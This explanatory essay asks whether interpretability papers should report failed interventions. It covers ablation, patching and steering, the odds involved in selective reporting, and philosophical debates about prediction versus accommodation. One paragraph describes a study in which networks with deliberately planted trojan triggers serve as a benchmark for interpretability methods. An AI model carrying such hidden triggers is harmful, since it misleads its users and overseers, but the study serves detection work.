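# Should Interpretability Papers Report Their Failed Attempts? Hit Rates, Search Effort and Selective Reporting as Evidence of Understanding

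## How ideas about a model's insides are tested, and what papers leave out

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. This takes research because engineers specify only how a network learns, and training then produces a very large set of numbers that no person wrote. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the computations done with those numbers produce a given behaviour. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside a model to see whether the output changes as an idea about the mechanism predicts.

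Interpretability papers usually present the intervention that worked and seldom report how many others the researchers tried first. Some researchers consider this a serious gap in the evidence, while others consider it mostly harmless. The harder question underlying this disagreement is whether the share of attempts that succeed measures how well anyone understands the model.

### Activations, components and circuits

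A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In between, each of a stack of layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Training sets the model's weights, which determine how each layer's activations lead to those of the next. Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a shared running sum, so a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the rest of the model running.

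*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subset of these components and connections that jointly contributes to a particular behaviour. The parts of a circuit can also be features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept such as "Texas". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now tend to look for features spread over many neurons.

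Finding a pattern inside a model that correlates with a concept does not show that the model uses the pattern. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To learn whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

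### One intervention, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer through an intermediate step (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin stored during training.

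If the two-step hypothesis is right and the answer depends on an internal representation of Texas, then replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To find a replacement, the team ran the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model's output became "Sacramento", which there would be no reason to expect if the model relied on a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

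A changed output is weak evidence by itself, because any large enough disruption to a network will change its output. The experiment also needs a comparison with something that should stay the same. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features that promote naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed the capital-naming features directly, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They concluded that the model does use two-step reasoning in this example, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

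Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general formula for the size of such an effect:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output and z is the part of the model under study. The first term is m in an ordinary run, where z has its natural value z₁. The second is m when the researcher sets z to another value, z₂. If the probability of "Austin" were 0.8 in the ordinary run and 0.1 after the change, the effect would be 0.7.

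Some measurements of this kind can't test an idea because the method guarantees their result. Lindsey and colleagues note that their technique holds the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer automatically agree with their predicted diagram. They put most weight on the model's final output, which could have contradicted the prediction. A count of attempts should likewise include only interventions whose results could have gone against the idea being tested.

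### Ablation, patching and steering

Most interventions in the literature belong to one of three families. The bluntest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. For example, a researcher might set the output of one attention head to zero and check whether the model still completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher can also replace the output with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think the average is slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Both methods disturb everything the component was doing, so a head will look important in the Colosseum example whether it helps the model process English, identify the landmark or state a location.

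Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one layer's output with the saved values, and check whether the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that this part of the model handles the landmark. If the saved values came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would instead locate the part that handles the prompt's language.

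Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while the model produces text. For example, a researcher could average the activations on examples of refusing a request, subtract the average on examples of complying, and add the result to make refusals more frequent. Much of the method's appeal is that it takes little compute and leaves the weights unchanged.

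Each of these procedures involves choices, such as the layer, the pair of prompts or the strength of the push, that the final result may not show. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory work, in which researchers typically patch components one at a time across the model to get ideas, from confirmatory work, in which they check a circuit they have already proposed. If researchers sweep over forty layers without predicting which will matter, the layers they don't choose are not failed predictions. Those layers are still part of the search effort, and a reader who sees only the chosen layer cannot tell how wide the search was.

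Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching from probabilities to the raw scores behind them can also change which components rank as important. The published summary is often a single number, and Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers may report one estimate even after watching an evaluation while it runs or redirecting it towards suspected failures. Readers are then unsure how much of the figure reflects the model and how much reflects how the researchers ran the evaluation.

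### Producing an effect and understanding a mechanism

In their 2025 review of open problems in interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's mechanisms as being able to use knowledge of them to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. This definition makes understanding something researchers can check. It requires both knowledge of the mechanisms and the ability to use it, but a researcher may reach a practical goal without that knowledge, through an intervention whose workings remain obscure.

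The predictive half can be tested with new interventions. Someone who has watched a model for long enough may predict its ordinary answers quite well without knowing anything about its insides. That experience helps little once a researcher alters a component, because nobody has watched the altered model, but knowing what the component does should help. If the two-step account of the Dallas prompt is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict what happens when they substitute other states, or something that is not a state at all. Lindsey and colleagues did try replacements that were not states, and these worked but required a stronger intervention. The team suggested that such features fit less naturally into the circuit, but as a comment on the result rather than a prediction. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability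 claims more generally to be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible, and they complain that the same intervention often fails to produce the same shift across similar inputs.

Researchers can therefore base two different claims on one successful experiment. Suppose a team wants to make a model more honest and tests thirty candidate steering vectors, taken from different layers and different sets of examples. Twenty-nine do nothing useful. The thirtieth makes the answers more honest on 95% of a fresh set of prompts, and another laboratory replicates the result. This is good evidence for the effect claim, that the vector reliably pushes the model towards honest answers. The understanding claim is that the team knows how the model produces honest answers well enough to predict what further interventions will do. The thirtieth vector's success does not establish this, because nobody on the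 team could have said beforehand which of the thirty would work.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as their example. If changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse, the experiment is evidence that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new kind of attack on the model.

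*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors made from the same examples but with differently worded prompts. The vectors had similar effects but often pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Several quite different vectors can therefore produce about the same change, so finding one that works is only weak evidence of which direction, if any, the model itself uses.

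There has been some progress on forecasting. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that two properties of the training examples predict how reliably a vector will steer. These are how closely the individual differences in activation agree in direction, and how cleanly the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the vector. A team with thirty candidates could use such measurements to improve its guesses, although they still fall short of explaining the mechanism.

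How well researchers can control a model's behaviour is not proof of how well they understand it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still fail to control the behaviour reliably, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. An intervention that works in one model may also fail in another.

### Three ratios with one name

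Much of the argument about success rates is hard to follow because the phrase covers three quantities.

One is the share of *inputs* on which a single intervention has the intended effect. The 95% in the invented honesty case is an example. Steering studies publish real figures, some of them poor. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many of its datasets the vector pushed almost half the inputs the wrong way, even when the test inputs were of the same kind as the training examples. An average over all inputs can hide these failures.

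Another measure is the share of hypotheses within one project that survived their tests. For the honesty team, that share is one in thirty, or about 3%, if each vector counts as a separate hypothesis about where and how to intervene. This figure and the 95% are both correct, but neither can be calculated from the other.

Another hit rate is the share of *tasks* on which a general method yields anything. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this one. They estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they tell readers that the examples shown are success cases. This estimate is valuable, but it does not show how many proposed mechanisms failed when the team intervened on them, and "satisfying insight" is a judgement rather than a measurement. A second figure in the same paper is even harder to interpret. When the team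 studied how the model writes rhyming verse, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other half or their tools had missed the planning.

Published papers usually give the ratio across inputs and occasionally the ratio across tasks, often when discussing limitations. They tend to leave out the ratio across hypotheses. The dispute is about this ratio, partly because enough attempts can produce a hit by luck. Even calls for openness do not always cover it. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls and advise authors to test on random or complete slices of data and to report negative cases, but this advice mainly addresses the choice of inputs and tasks. They also propose a shared public platform where researchers would post negative and partial results that do not fit into papers,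 which comes closer to a record of abandoned hypotheses.

Practical advice to authors tends to mix several standards. The essay *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* tells them to disclose how cherry-picked their qualitative evidence is, accepts one trustworthy example as proof that something exists, and gives more credit to predictions specified before the experiment. Each of these standards, taken further on its own, leads to a different position. The first is that researchers should report every attempt, because a reader cannot weigh the hits without knowing about the misses. Lan and colleagues come close to this view. The second is that a finding should be judged on its own evidence, so a sufficiently striking pattern is real however many uninteresting things its discoverers looked at first. Olah and Jermyn are among those who hold this view, in *Reflections on Qualitative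 Research*. The third is that researchers should state their predictions beforehand, so that anyone can tell a test from a search. The circuit study *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) did this with a time-stamped public record before its confirmatory runs.

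## The case for reporting every attempt

A published hit looks the same whether its authors predicted it on the first try or found it on the thirtieth. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, describes how this leaves a sceptical reader unable to tell from a single claim whether the researcher has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. The argument for reporting every attempt is that the failed ones provide much of the information this reader lacks.

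No one in interpretability seems to have argued in print that papers should report every attempt. The closest demand comes from statistics. The American Statistical Association's statement of January 2016, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, along with every decision about data collection, every analysis and every p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, under a specified statistical model such as one with no real effect.) The statement adds that selective reporting can be a problem even without many formal tests, whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results and don't tell the reader. That matters for interpretability because many of its papers contain no p-values.

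Critics inside the field have asked for only parts of this, such as falsifiable hypotheses, representative examples and published negative results, so the full case also has to draw on statistics and philosophy.

### What thirty tries do to one hit

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

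P(at least one hit in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Someone whose guesses succeed 5% of the time has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of at least one success in thirty tries, so they will probably have something to publish.

Suppose one researcher understands the model and has a hit rate of 60%, while another guesses and has a hit rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report favours understanding over guessing. It is the probability of the report if the researcher understands the model, divided by its probability if the researcher is guessing.

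If the researcher made one attempt and it worked, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05, or 12 to 1 in favour of understanding. If the researcher made thirty attempts and the reader learns only that at least one worked, the ratio is (1 − 0.4^30) / (1 − 0.95^30), or about 1.27 to 1. A reader who started at 50% would be 92% confident of understanding after the first report and 56% confident after the second.

The full record of 29 misses and one hit gives a very different answer:

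(0.60 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.95)^29 ≈ 1 / 6,500,000,000

One hit in thirty tries favours guessing by about 6.5 billion to one. The number of possible positions for the hit is the same for both researchers, so it cancels out. Each miss multiplies the odds in favour of guessing by about 2.4, so three misses are enough to cancel one hit.

| Attempts | Reader learns only that at least one worked | Reader learns that exactly one worked |
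|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 1 for understanding | 12 to 1 for understanding |
| 3 | 6.6 to 1 for understanding | 2.1 to 1 for understanding |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 for understanding | 200 to 1 for guessing |
| 30 | 1.27 to 1 for understanding | 6.5 billion to 1 for guessing |

Omitting failures from papers also harms researchers who had none. Suppose a reader sees one hit and thinks it equally likely that the authors made one attempt or thirty, whether or not they understood the model. The hit then favors understanding by only about 1.9 to 1. A hit known to have come on the first try would favor it by 12 to 1, but an author who succeeded that way loses most of this evidence because readers can't distinguish the paper from the others.

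*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) derives a general version of the formula for scientists who try one legitimate analysis after another until a result reaches statistical significance. If they never publish a failure, the effect of a significant result on readers' beliefs shrinks towards zero as the number of tries grows without limit. Pollanen thinks most real fields are less extreme, because researchers sometimes stop and publish a failure instead of trying again. Most of the loss of evidential value comes from long searches that go unreported. If the two invented researchers stopped and published a failure after half of their misses, a published hit would still favour understanding by at least 7.9 to 1, however long they were otherwise prepared to continue.

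The billions in the example depend on assumptions that interpretability projects rarely meet, such as that the attempts are independent. Steering vectors made from the same examples at neighbouring layers will often succeed or fail together, so thirty of them may provide no more information than five or six unrelated attempts. Pollanen notes that dependence between attempts can weaken or strengthen the inflation, according to how they are related. Researchers also learn as they go. Someone who fails 29 times, works out why and then succeeds may well understand the model by the end, but readers couldn't tell this from the number of attempts alone.

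The example also assumes that every attempt is equally difficult. Some interventions may be so hard to forecast that even an expert would be right only 5% of the time, and a miss on one of these is not evidence of guessing. A team that takes on hard cases could have a worse record than a less knowledgeable team that avoids them. If a team tested its thirty vectors without predicting which would work, the misses are only search effort, and the 1.27 to 1 figure applies.

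Finally, the two success rates are invented, and the odds depend heavily on them. If a researcher who understands the model hits only 20% of the time, the record of 29 misses and one hit favours guessing by about 36.5 to 1. At 10%, the figure is 2.4 to 1. But under the other assumptions, this record favours guessing for any expert rate above the guesser's 5%, so a failure count is informative even when nobody can turn it into exact odds.

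### Why a prediction may count for more than a fit

So far each attempt has had a stated hypothesis, which defines what would count as a hit. Researchers who look at the results first can choose a hypothesis that fits those results, and there is no obvious limit to how many hypotheses they could have chosen.

In *Reasoning from Samples*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce showed the danger of looking for patterns without a question in mind. He picked five eminent people from a biographical index by taking the first name on pages 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900. Of the four whose dates the index gave, three were born in a year ending in zero, three died in autumn, and all four died on a day of the month divisible by three. The sample was fair, but a general law about eminent people based on any of these facts would be absurd. Peirce explained that every sample is peculiar in countless ways,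 so anyone who examines one without a question already in mind is bound to find a pattern. He concluded that researchers must decide which characteristic they are investigating before they look, a rule he called predesignation.

If Peirce had named the pattern in the days of death beforehand, the chance of all four fitting it would have been about 1 in 81. But he found it by scanning the dates and passing over unremarkable patterns, each of which took him a moment to reject and left no record. An interpretability researcher who scans the texts that activate a feature, looking for what they have in common, does much the same, so any honest count of the hypotheses tried will be rough.

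Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when somebody built the theory to fit it. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, first published in 1988, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among its supporters and Mill and Keynes among its opponents. Maher's own argument uses a coin example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. One person watches 99 tosses with no apparent pattern, records them and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists and the data are identical, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss.

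The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)^99, so the second person much more likely has some reliable method. The first person's list would have matched the tosses however they fell, so the match is no evidence that this person can predict the next one. The same argument applies to the understanding claim, which is partly a claim about what the researchers can predict.

Judging whether correct predictions reflect skill also requires seeing everyone's predictions. If a thousand people each guessed the results of ten fair coin tosses, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them got all ten right. A reader who saw only the successful list would wrongly conclude that its author had a method for predicting the tosses.

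Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, a hypothesis proposed in advance is more credible only because it usually has some earlier knowledge behind it, and a mere guess gains nothing from coming first. This seems right about the effect claim, because what a steering vector does to a model cannot depend on when somebody thought of it. But readers seldom know how much the researchers knew before an experiment. The researchers' record of hits and misses is evidence of how much they knew, so even a reader who agrees with Keynes has a reason to ask for the record.

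In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2019) holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. A single attempt is a severe test of the invented guesser, who will fail it 95% of the time. Trying up to thirty interventions and publishing the first success is not a severe test, because the guesser will find a success 79% of the time. Rubin (2025) explains that, on Mayo's account, cherry-picking and selective reporting do harm by increasing the probability that a procedure passes a hypothesis in error. Statisticians who accept the likelihood principle deny that such error probabilities matter once the data are in, and Mayo (2025) places this disagreement at the centre of the long quarrel between Bayesian and frequentist statistics.

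The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Mayo's examples, a study of whether infant experiences such as nursing, weaning and toilet training were related to later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The investigators found several high correlations, but they had examined so many pairs that some high correlations were likely even if no real relationship existed.

Mayo does not conclude that researchers must always state a hypothesis first. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score builds the claim from the data, but could hardly have arrived at it if it were false. Similarly, when an interpretability team ablates an attention head and reports the average drop in accuracy on its prompts, whether that figure is correct doesn't depend on how many other heads the team examined. But if the team also claims that this head is the mechanism for the task,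 and chose it because ablating it caused the largest drop among several hundred heads, readers need to know how many heads the team compared.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, are similarly selective. All data contain some noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can match the noise as well as the pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. This is overfitting. They suggest that building a theory to fit known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this risk. One safeguard, the Akaike information criterion, estimates a model's predictive accuracy as follows:

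score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Each extra parameter must therefore improve the fit by a certain amount to be worth including. Hitchcock and Sober argue that when readers can calculate and compare such scores, it no longer matters how the scientists arrived at their theories. When readers cannot, a successful prediction is useful indirect evidence that the scientists did not overfit. Readers of interpretability papers usually cannot calculate such scores. A finished circuit diagram does not show how many layers, thresholds and sets of prompts the researchers adjusted, and there is no settled way to convert those choices into a number of parameters. An account of the search would at least let readers judge how much room there was for overfitting.

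Scientists' attitudes to misconduct suggest that they already give prediction some extra weight over fitting known results. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who presents results she already has as though she had predicted them. Most people would call this deceitful. The natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has, which makes sense only if fitting known results supports a theory less than predicting new ones. A paper gives a milder version of the same false impression when it presents the thirtieth intervention tried as if the hypothesis had led straight to it.

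A prediction may deserve less trust in one respect than a theory fitted to existing data. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that learning that a scientist fitted a theory to existing data makes it less likely that somebody manipulated or invented the data. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it. This is a good reason to check successful predictions carefully, but not to leave out the failed ones.

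### What interpretability's critics have asked for

In 2020 Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field relied on intuition and attractive visualisations instead of testing hypotheses. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that an earlier team had found in a language model. The neuron's activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but the network seems to have relied on it little, because it could still detect sentiment almost as well after other researchers ablated the neuron.

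Morcos and Leavitt show how to improve a hypothesis in stages. They begin with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could contradict this, because nobody has said what being the foundation would involve. A better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding some would reveal little about whether the network needs them. A version they rate as average predicts that ablating them will reduce the network's accuracy. The strong version predicts, for example, that ablating neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons. If so, removing those patterns should do more damage than removing single neurons.

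Counting failures requires hypotheses of this kind, although Morcos and Leavitt do not ask for such a count. A researcher who held the first version would have a perfect record because it can never fail, whereas the strong version can fail in several ways, all of them informative. Morcos and Leavitt also warn that inspecting visualisations by eye makes it easy to select the striking ones, perhaps unintentionally, and they ask authors to show where an example lies in the whole distribution.

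In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and found that such selection was common. A well-chosen example can help readers grasp an idea, but it is a problem when authors base their argument on a series of chosen examples without accounting for how many they had to choose from. A large network contains so many neurons and possible subnetworks that anyone looking for a few that seem to fit together sensibly can expect to find some. For instance, the opening pictures in a well-known 2017 article on visualising neurons are easy to describe, while typical pictures from a deep layer of a comparable network are much less clear.

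This kind of selection affects the direction of the field as well as the credibility of single papers. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will tend to develop methods with impressive best cases, but people who want to find dangerous faults in an AI system need methods that work well on average, or even in the worst case. The selection may also begin before a paper's first experiment, since several prominent circuit studies give no reason for their choice of task.

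Casper and colleagues gave an example of fuller reporting in 2023. They took networks containing twelve trojans, which are hidden triggers deliberately planted to change a network's behaviour, and tested whether nine interpretability methods could help people identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. They published the success rate for all 108 combinations of method and trojan. Even the better methods averaged less than 50%, which readers would not have learned from a paper that focused on the most successful combinations. The hit rate is complete across tasks, but it does not include ideas that the designers of the nine methods had abandoned earlier.

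*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) comes closer to asking researchers to report every attempt, though it is about machine learning in general. It describes researchers who test various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. It recommends borrowing multiverse analysis from psychology, in which researchers report results for all reasonable settings, not just the ones they prefer. A multiverse analysis would show whether a steering vector works only at one layer and one strength. It would not necessarily show how the researchers arrived at that result, because it may include settings they never tried and omit hypotheses they dropped.

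They also argue that when researchers don't publish failed experiments, other teams waste time and computing power repeating them. The shared platform for negative results that Lan and colleagues propose would reduce this waste even if nobody used it to calculate a hit rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the same parallel with psychology, but its main remedy is to compare findings with explicit baselines, such as what a method appears to discover in a random network.

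### Whether a held-out test makes the count unnecessary

Many researchers would reply that they already have an easier safeguard, which is to choose an intervention using one set of prompts and test it on different ones. Suppose the team with thirty candidate honesty vectors tests its favourite on 100 new prompts and gets 95 honest answers. If the vector did nothing and the model had an even chance of answering each prompt honestly, the probability of 95 or more honest answers would be less than one in 10^22. This probability is the same whether the team began with thirty candidates or three thousand, because it chose among them using other prompts. This is the kind of protection against overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober have in mind.

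The reply succeeds for the effect claim, because readers who only want to know whether the vector makes this model more honest on prompts of this kind can ignore the 29 failures.

The claim of understanding, however, concerns other interventions. Fresh prompts all test the same vector, so they provide little evidence for that claim. The team's experience with the other 29 vectors is much more relevant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a real case in which steering vectors were highly effective on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, although the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside it was "highly incomplete". The essay treats this as good news because it means useful work doesn't have to wait for deep understanding. The case also shows that researchers can establish an effect without being able to explain it.

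A held-out test can address the claim that the team understands the model if the team holds out interventions instead of prompts. Suppose the team now writes down predictions for twenty new interventions and twelve come true. With the success rates used earlier, this favours understanding by almost 9 billion to one, slightly more than the 6.5 billion to one by which the original record favoured guessing. The most plausible explanation for both records is that the team learned something from its failures. Readers might still want to see the early misses to find out what the team learned from them, but they would no longer need them to decide whether it understood the model. They would still need them for that if the team had tested only new prompts.

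## The case for judging a finding on its own evidence

Some researchers think that people who demand the full record misunderstand how young sciences make discoveries. Olah and Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, make the fullest case for this view in their essay on qualitative research.

### A field still looking for its hypotheses

Sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries and only later learn to measure. Microscopists discovered cells many decades before anyone could use white blood cell counts in cancer research. Chemists knew about spectral lines before Bohr showed what they reveal about electrons. Because entirely new sciences are rare, most researchers trained in mature ones, and Olah and Jermyn worry that they bring the wrong instincts to a new one.

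In a mature field, researchers usually know which hypotheses are worth comparing. For example, physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against a specific rival theory, and a single measurement may be enough to decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, so even careful testing could only have identified the best of several wrong answers.

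Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in a similar position, since researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. If they are right, the main task is to find hypotheses worth considering, and most of this work has no hit rate, because someone browsing a model's activations has made no predictions that could fail.

They also distrust summary numbers in a field that does not yet know what to measure. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet, for example, share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They complain that some interpretability papers define a metric, assume that it tracks the property of interest, and then measure it with great care. Their own team once made a similar mistake with a change to its method for finding features. The summary statistics looked promising, and the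 researchers did not discover that they were misleading until they inspected the features themselves. A hit rate is open to the same complaint because somebody has to choose the measure that defines a hit, and a team that relied on those misleading statistics could have reported an excellent hit rate.

### Structure that chance would not produce

Without established measures, researchers need another way to tell discoveries from coincidences. Olah and Jermyn propose using what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source. Such a pattern must therefore reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

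Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke, who drew the cells he saw through a microscope in the seventeenth century. The cells were too complex to be an artefact of the lens and too orderly to be noise. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never mentioned them, the cells would still have been real. Olah and Jermyn find similar structure in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which some neurons detect curves. They consider the pattern of weights connecting these neurons too intricate to be noise.

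Some arithmetic shows why the number of looks might not matter. If chance would produce a pattern this striking with probability q in one look, then:

P(at least one such pattern in k looks) ≤ k × q

If q is one in a trillion, a thousand unreported looks raise the probability of finding such a pattern by chance to at most one in a billion, which is still negligible. If q is one in a hundred, a hundred independent looks give a 63% chance of finding one, and the reader needs to know about them. Nobody can calculate q for Hooke's cells or for the curve detectors, so researchers have to judge by eye whether a pattern is far beyond what chance could produce.

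A variation on Maher's coin example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Marc Lange, supports the same conclusion. Suppose the 99 tosses had alternated between tails and heads. Someone who watched them and then predicted that the alternation would continue would seem about as trustworthy as someone who had predicted the whole sequence beforehand, because the pattern is visible in the tosses.

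But improbability alone is not enough. Any exact sequence of 99 tosses is as improbable as any other, including the unremarkable ones. Keynes (1921) made this point about "remarkable occurrences" in general in *A Treatise on Probability*. When a great many outcomes are possible, each may be extremely improbable beforehand, so the one that happens is not significant merely because it was improbable. He allowed that some patterns deserve more attention because they are more likely to have a discoverable cause, such as a long run of correct guesses at playing cards. But he denied that anyone should confidently adopt the first explanation that fits such a pattern. By this standard, striking structure in a network is an excellent reason to investigate but a much weaker reason to accept a particular explanation of it.

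Olah and Jermyn give a counterexample of their own. Saliency maps are pictures meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a network's output. Some methods produce maps that look highly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image. The maps may still reveal something about the network, but showing this would take some other argument or experiment.

A complete list of attempts helps readers judge whether a pattern arose by luck, but it wouldn't have exposed this problem. If every map inherits the outlines of its image, every map will look meaningful, and the researchers could truthfully report a perfect record. A control, such as running the same method on a network with random weights, would expose the problem.

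Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and they suggest this is one reason scientists distrust it. They expect obvious patterns to be unusually common in interpretability because the field is young. In mature fields, researchers have already found most of the obvious patterns and must carefully separate the remaining effects. Their argument should therefore become less useful as interpretability matures.

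### One good example and many failures

Claims that something exists need only one good example. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, generally wants authors to say how cherry-picked their examples are, but he makes an exception for existence claims in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He cites a circuit study that showed the existence of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove a component. A trustworthy experiment that finds self-repair in one network shows that it exists, and its absence from fifty others would show only that it is uncommon.

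The example still has to be trustworthy. Nanda advises researchers to ask how surprised they would be if a bug or misunderstanding had produced the result, and he tries to re-implement surprising experiments from scratch. He is sceptical of any p-value above .001 in exploratory work because there are so many possible hypotheses. He mentions a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p-values of .005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05.

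The stricter threshold roughly corrects for searches that readers cannot see. Suppose a team tests fifty independent ideas, all of them false. The chance of at least one false positive is 92% with a threshold of .05, but only about 5% with a threshold of .001. If the team tests two thousand ideas, the chance is about 86% even at .001. So with the stricter threshold, readers can do without an exact count of the ideas tested, but they still need to know roughly how many there were.

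Nanda also doubts that a failure reveals much by itself. A project can fail because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, so it is hard to draw conclusions from the failure without evidence that the researcher was competent. He says this about methods that people had expected to work, but it also applies to single interventions. A steering vector may do nothing because the idea behind it was wrong or because the researcher added it at the wrong position in the text.

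This can make a large difference to the odds. Suppose bugs spoil half of all attempts. The hit rate of the invented researcher who understands the model then falls from 60% to 30%, and the guesser's falls from 5% to 2.5%. A hit still favours understanding by 12 to 1, but a miss now favours guessing by only 1.4 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1. One hit and 29 misses would then favour guessing by about 1,200 to 1 instead of 6.5 billion to 1. Failures in unreliable experiments are weaker evidence than they look, though enough of them together still provide some evidence of guessing.

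Nanda still supports disclosure. He wants authors to show randomly selected examples alongside the chosen ones, and to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which after. He also regards good failed replications and negative results for promising hypotheses as valuable contributions, although he thinks many reviewers disagree.

Nanda gives extra credit to successful predictions, but he does not treat them as proof. One of his own projects studied whether small networks trained separately learn the same algorithm. He worked out what the algorithm should be before his team had its key evidence. The evidence seemed to fit, and he felt very confident, but later research found that the networks were doing something else, based on the same branch of mathematics.

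### Keynes on the order of hypothesis and data

Keynes argued that it makes no difference whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data. He gave the example of Bode's law, a numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. Suppose the rule were exactly true of seven planets. Somebody might have proposed it after examining all seven, or after examining six and then confirmed it with the seventh. Many people would find the rule more probable in the second case. Keynes disagreed, because he thought that the number of instances and the analogy between them are what matter, and these are the same in both cases.

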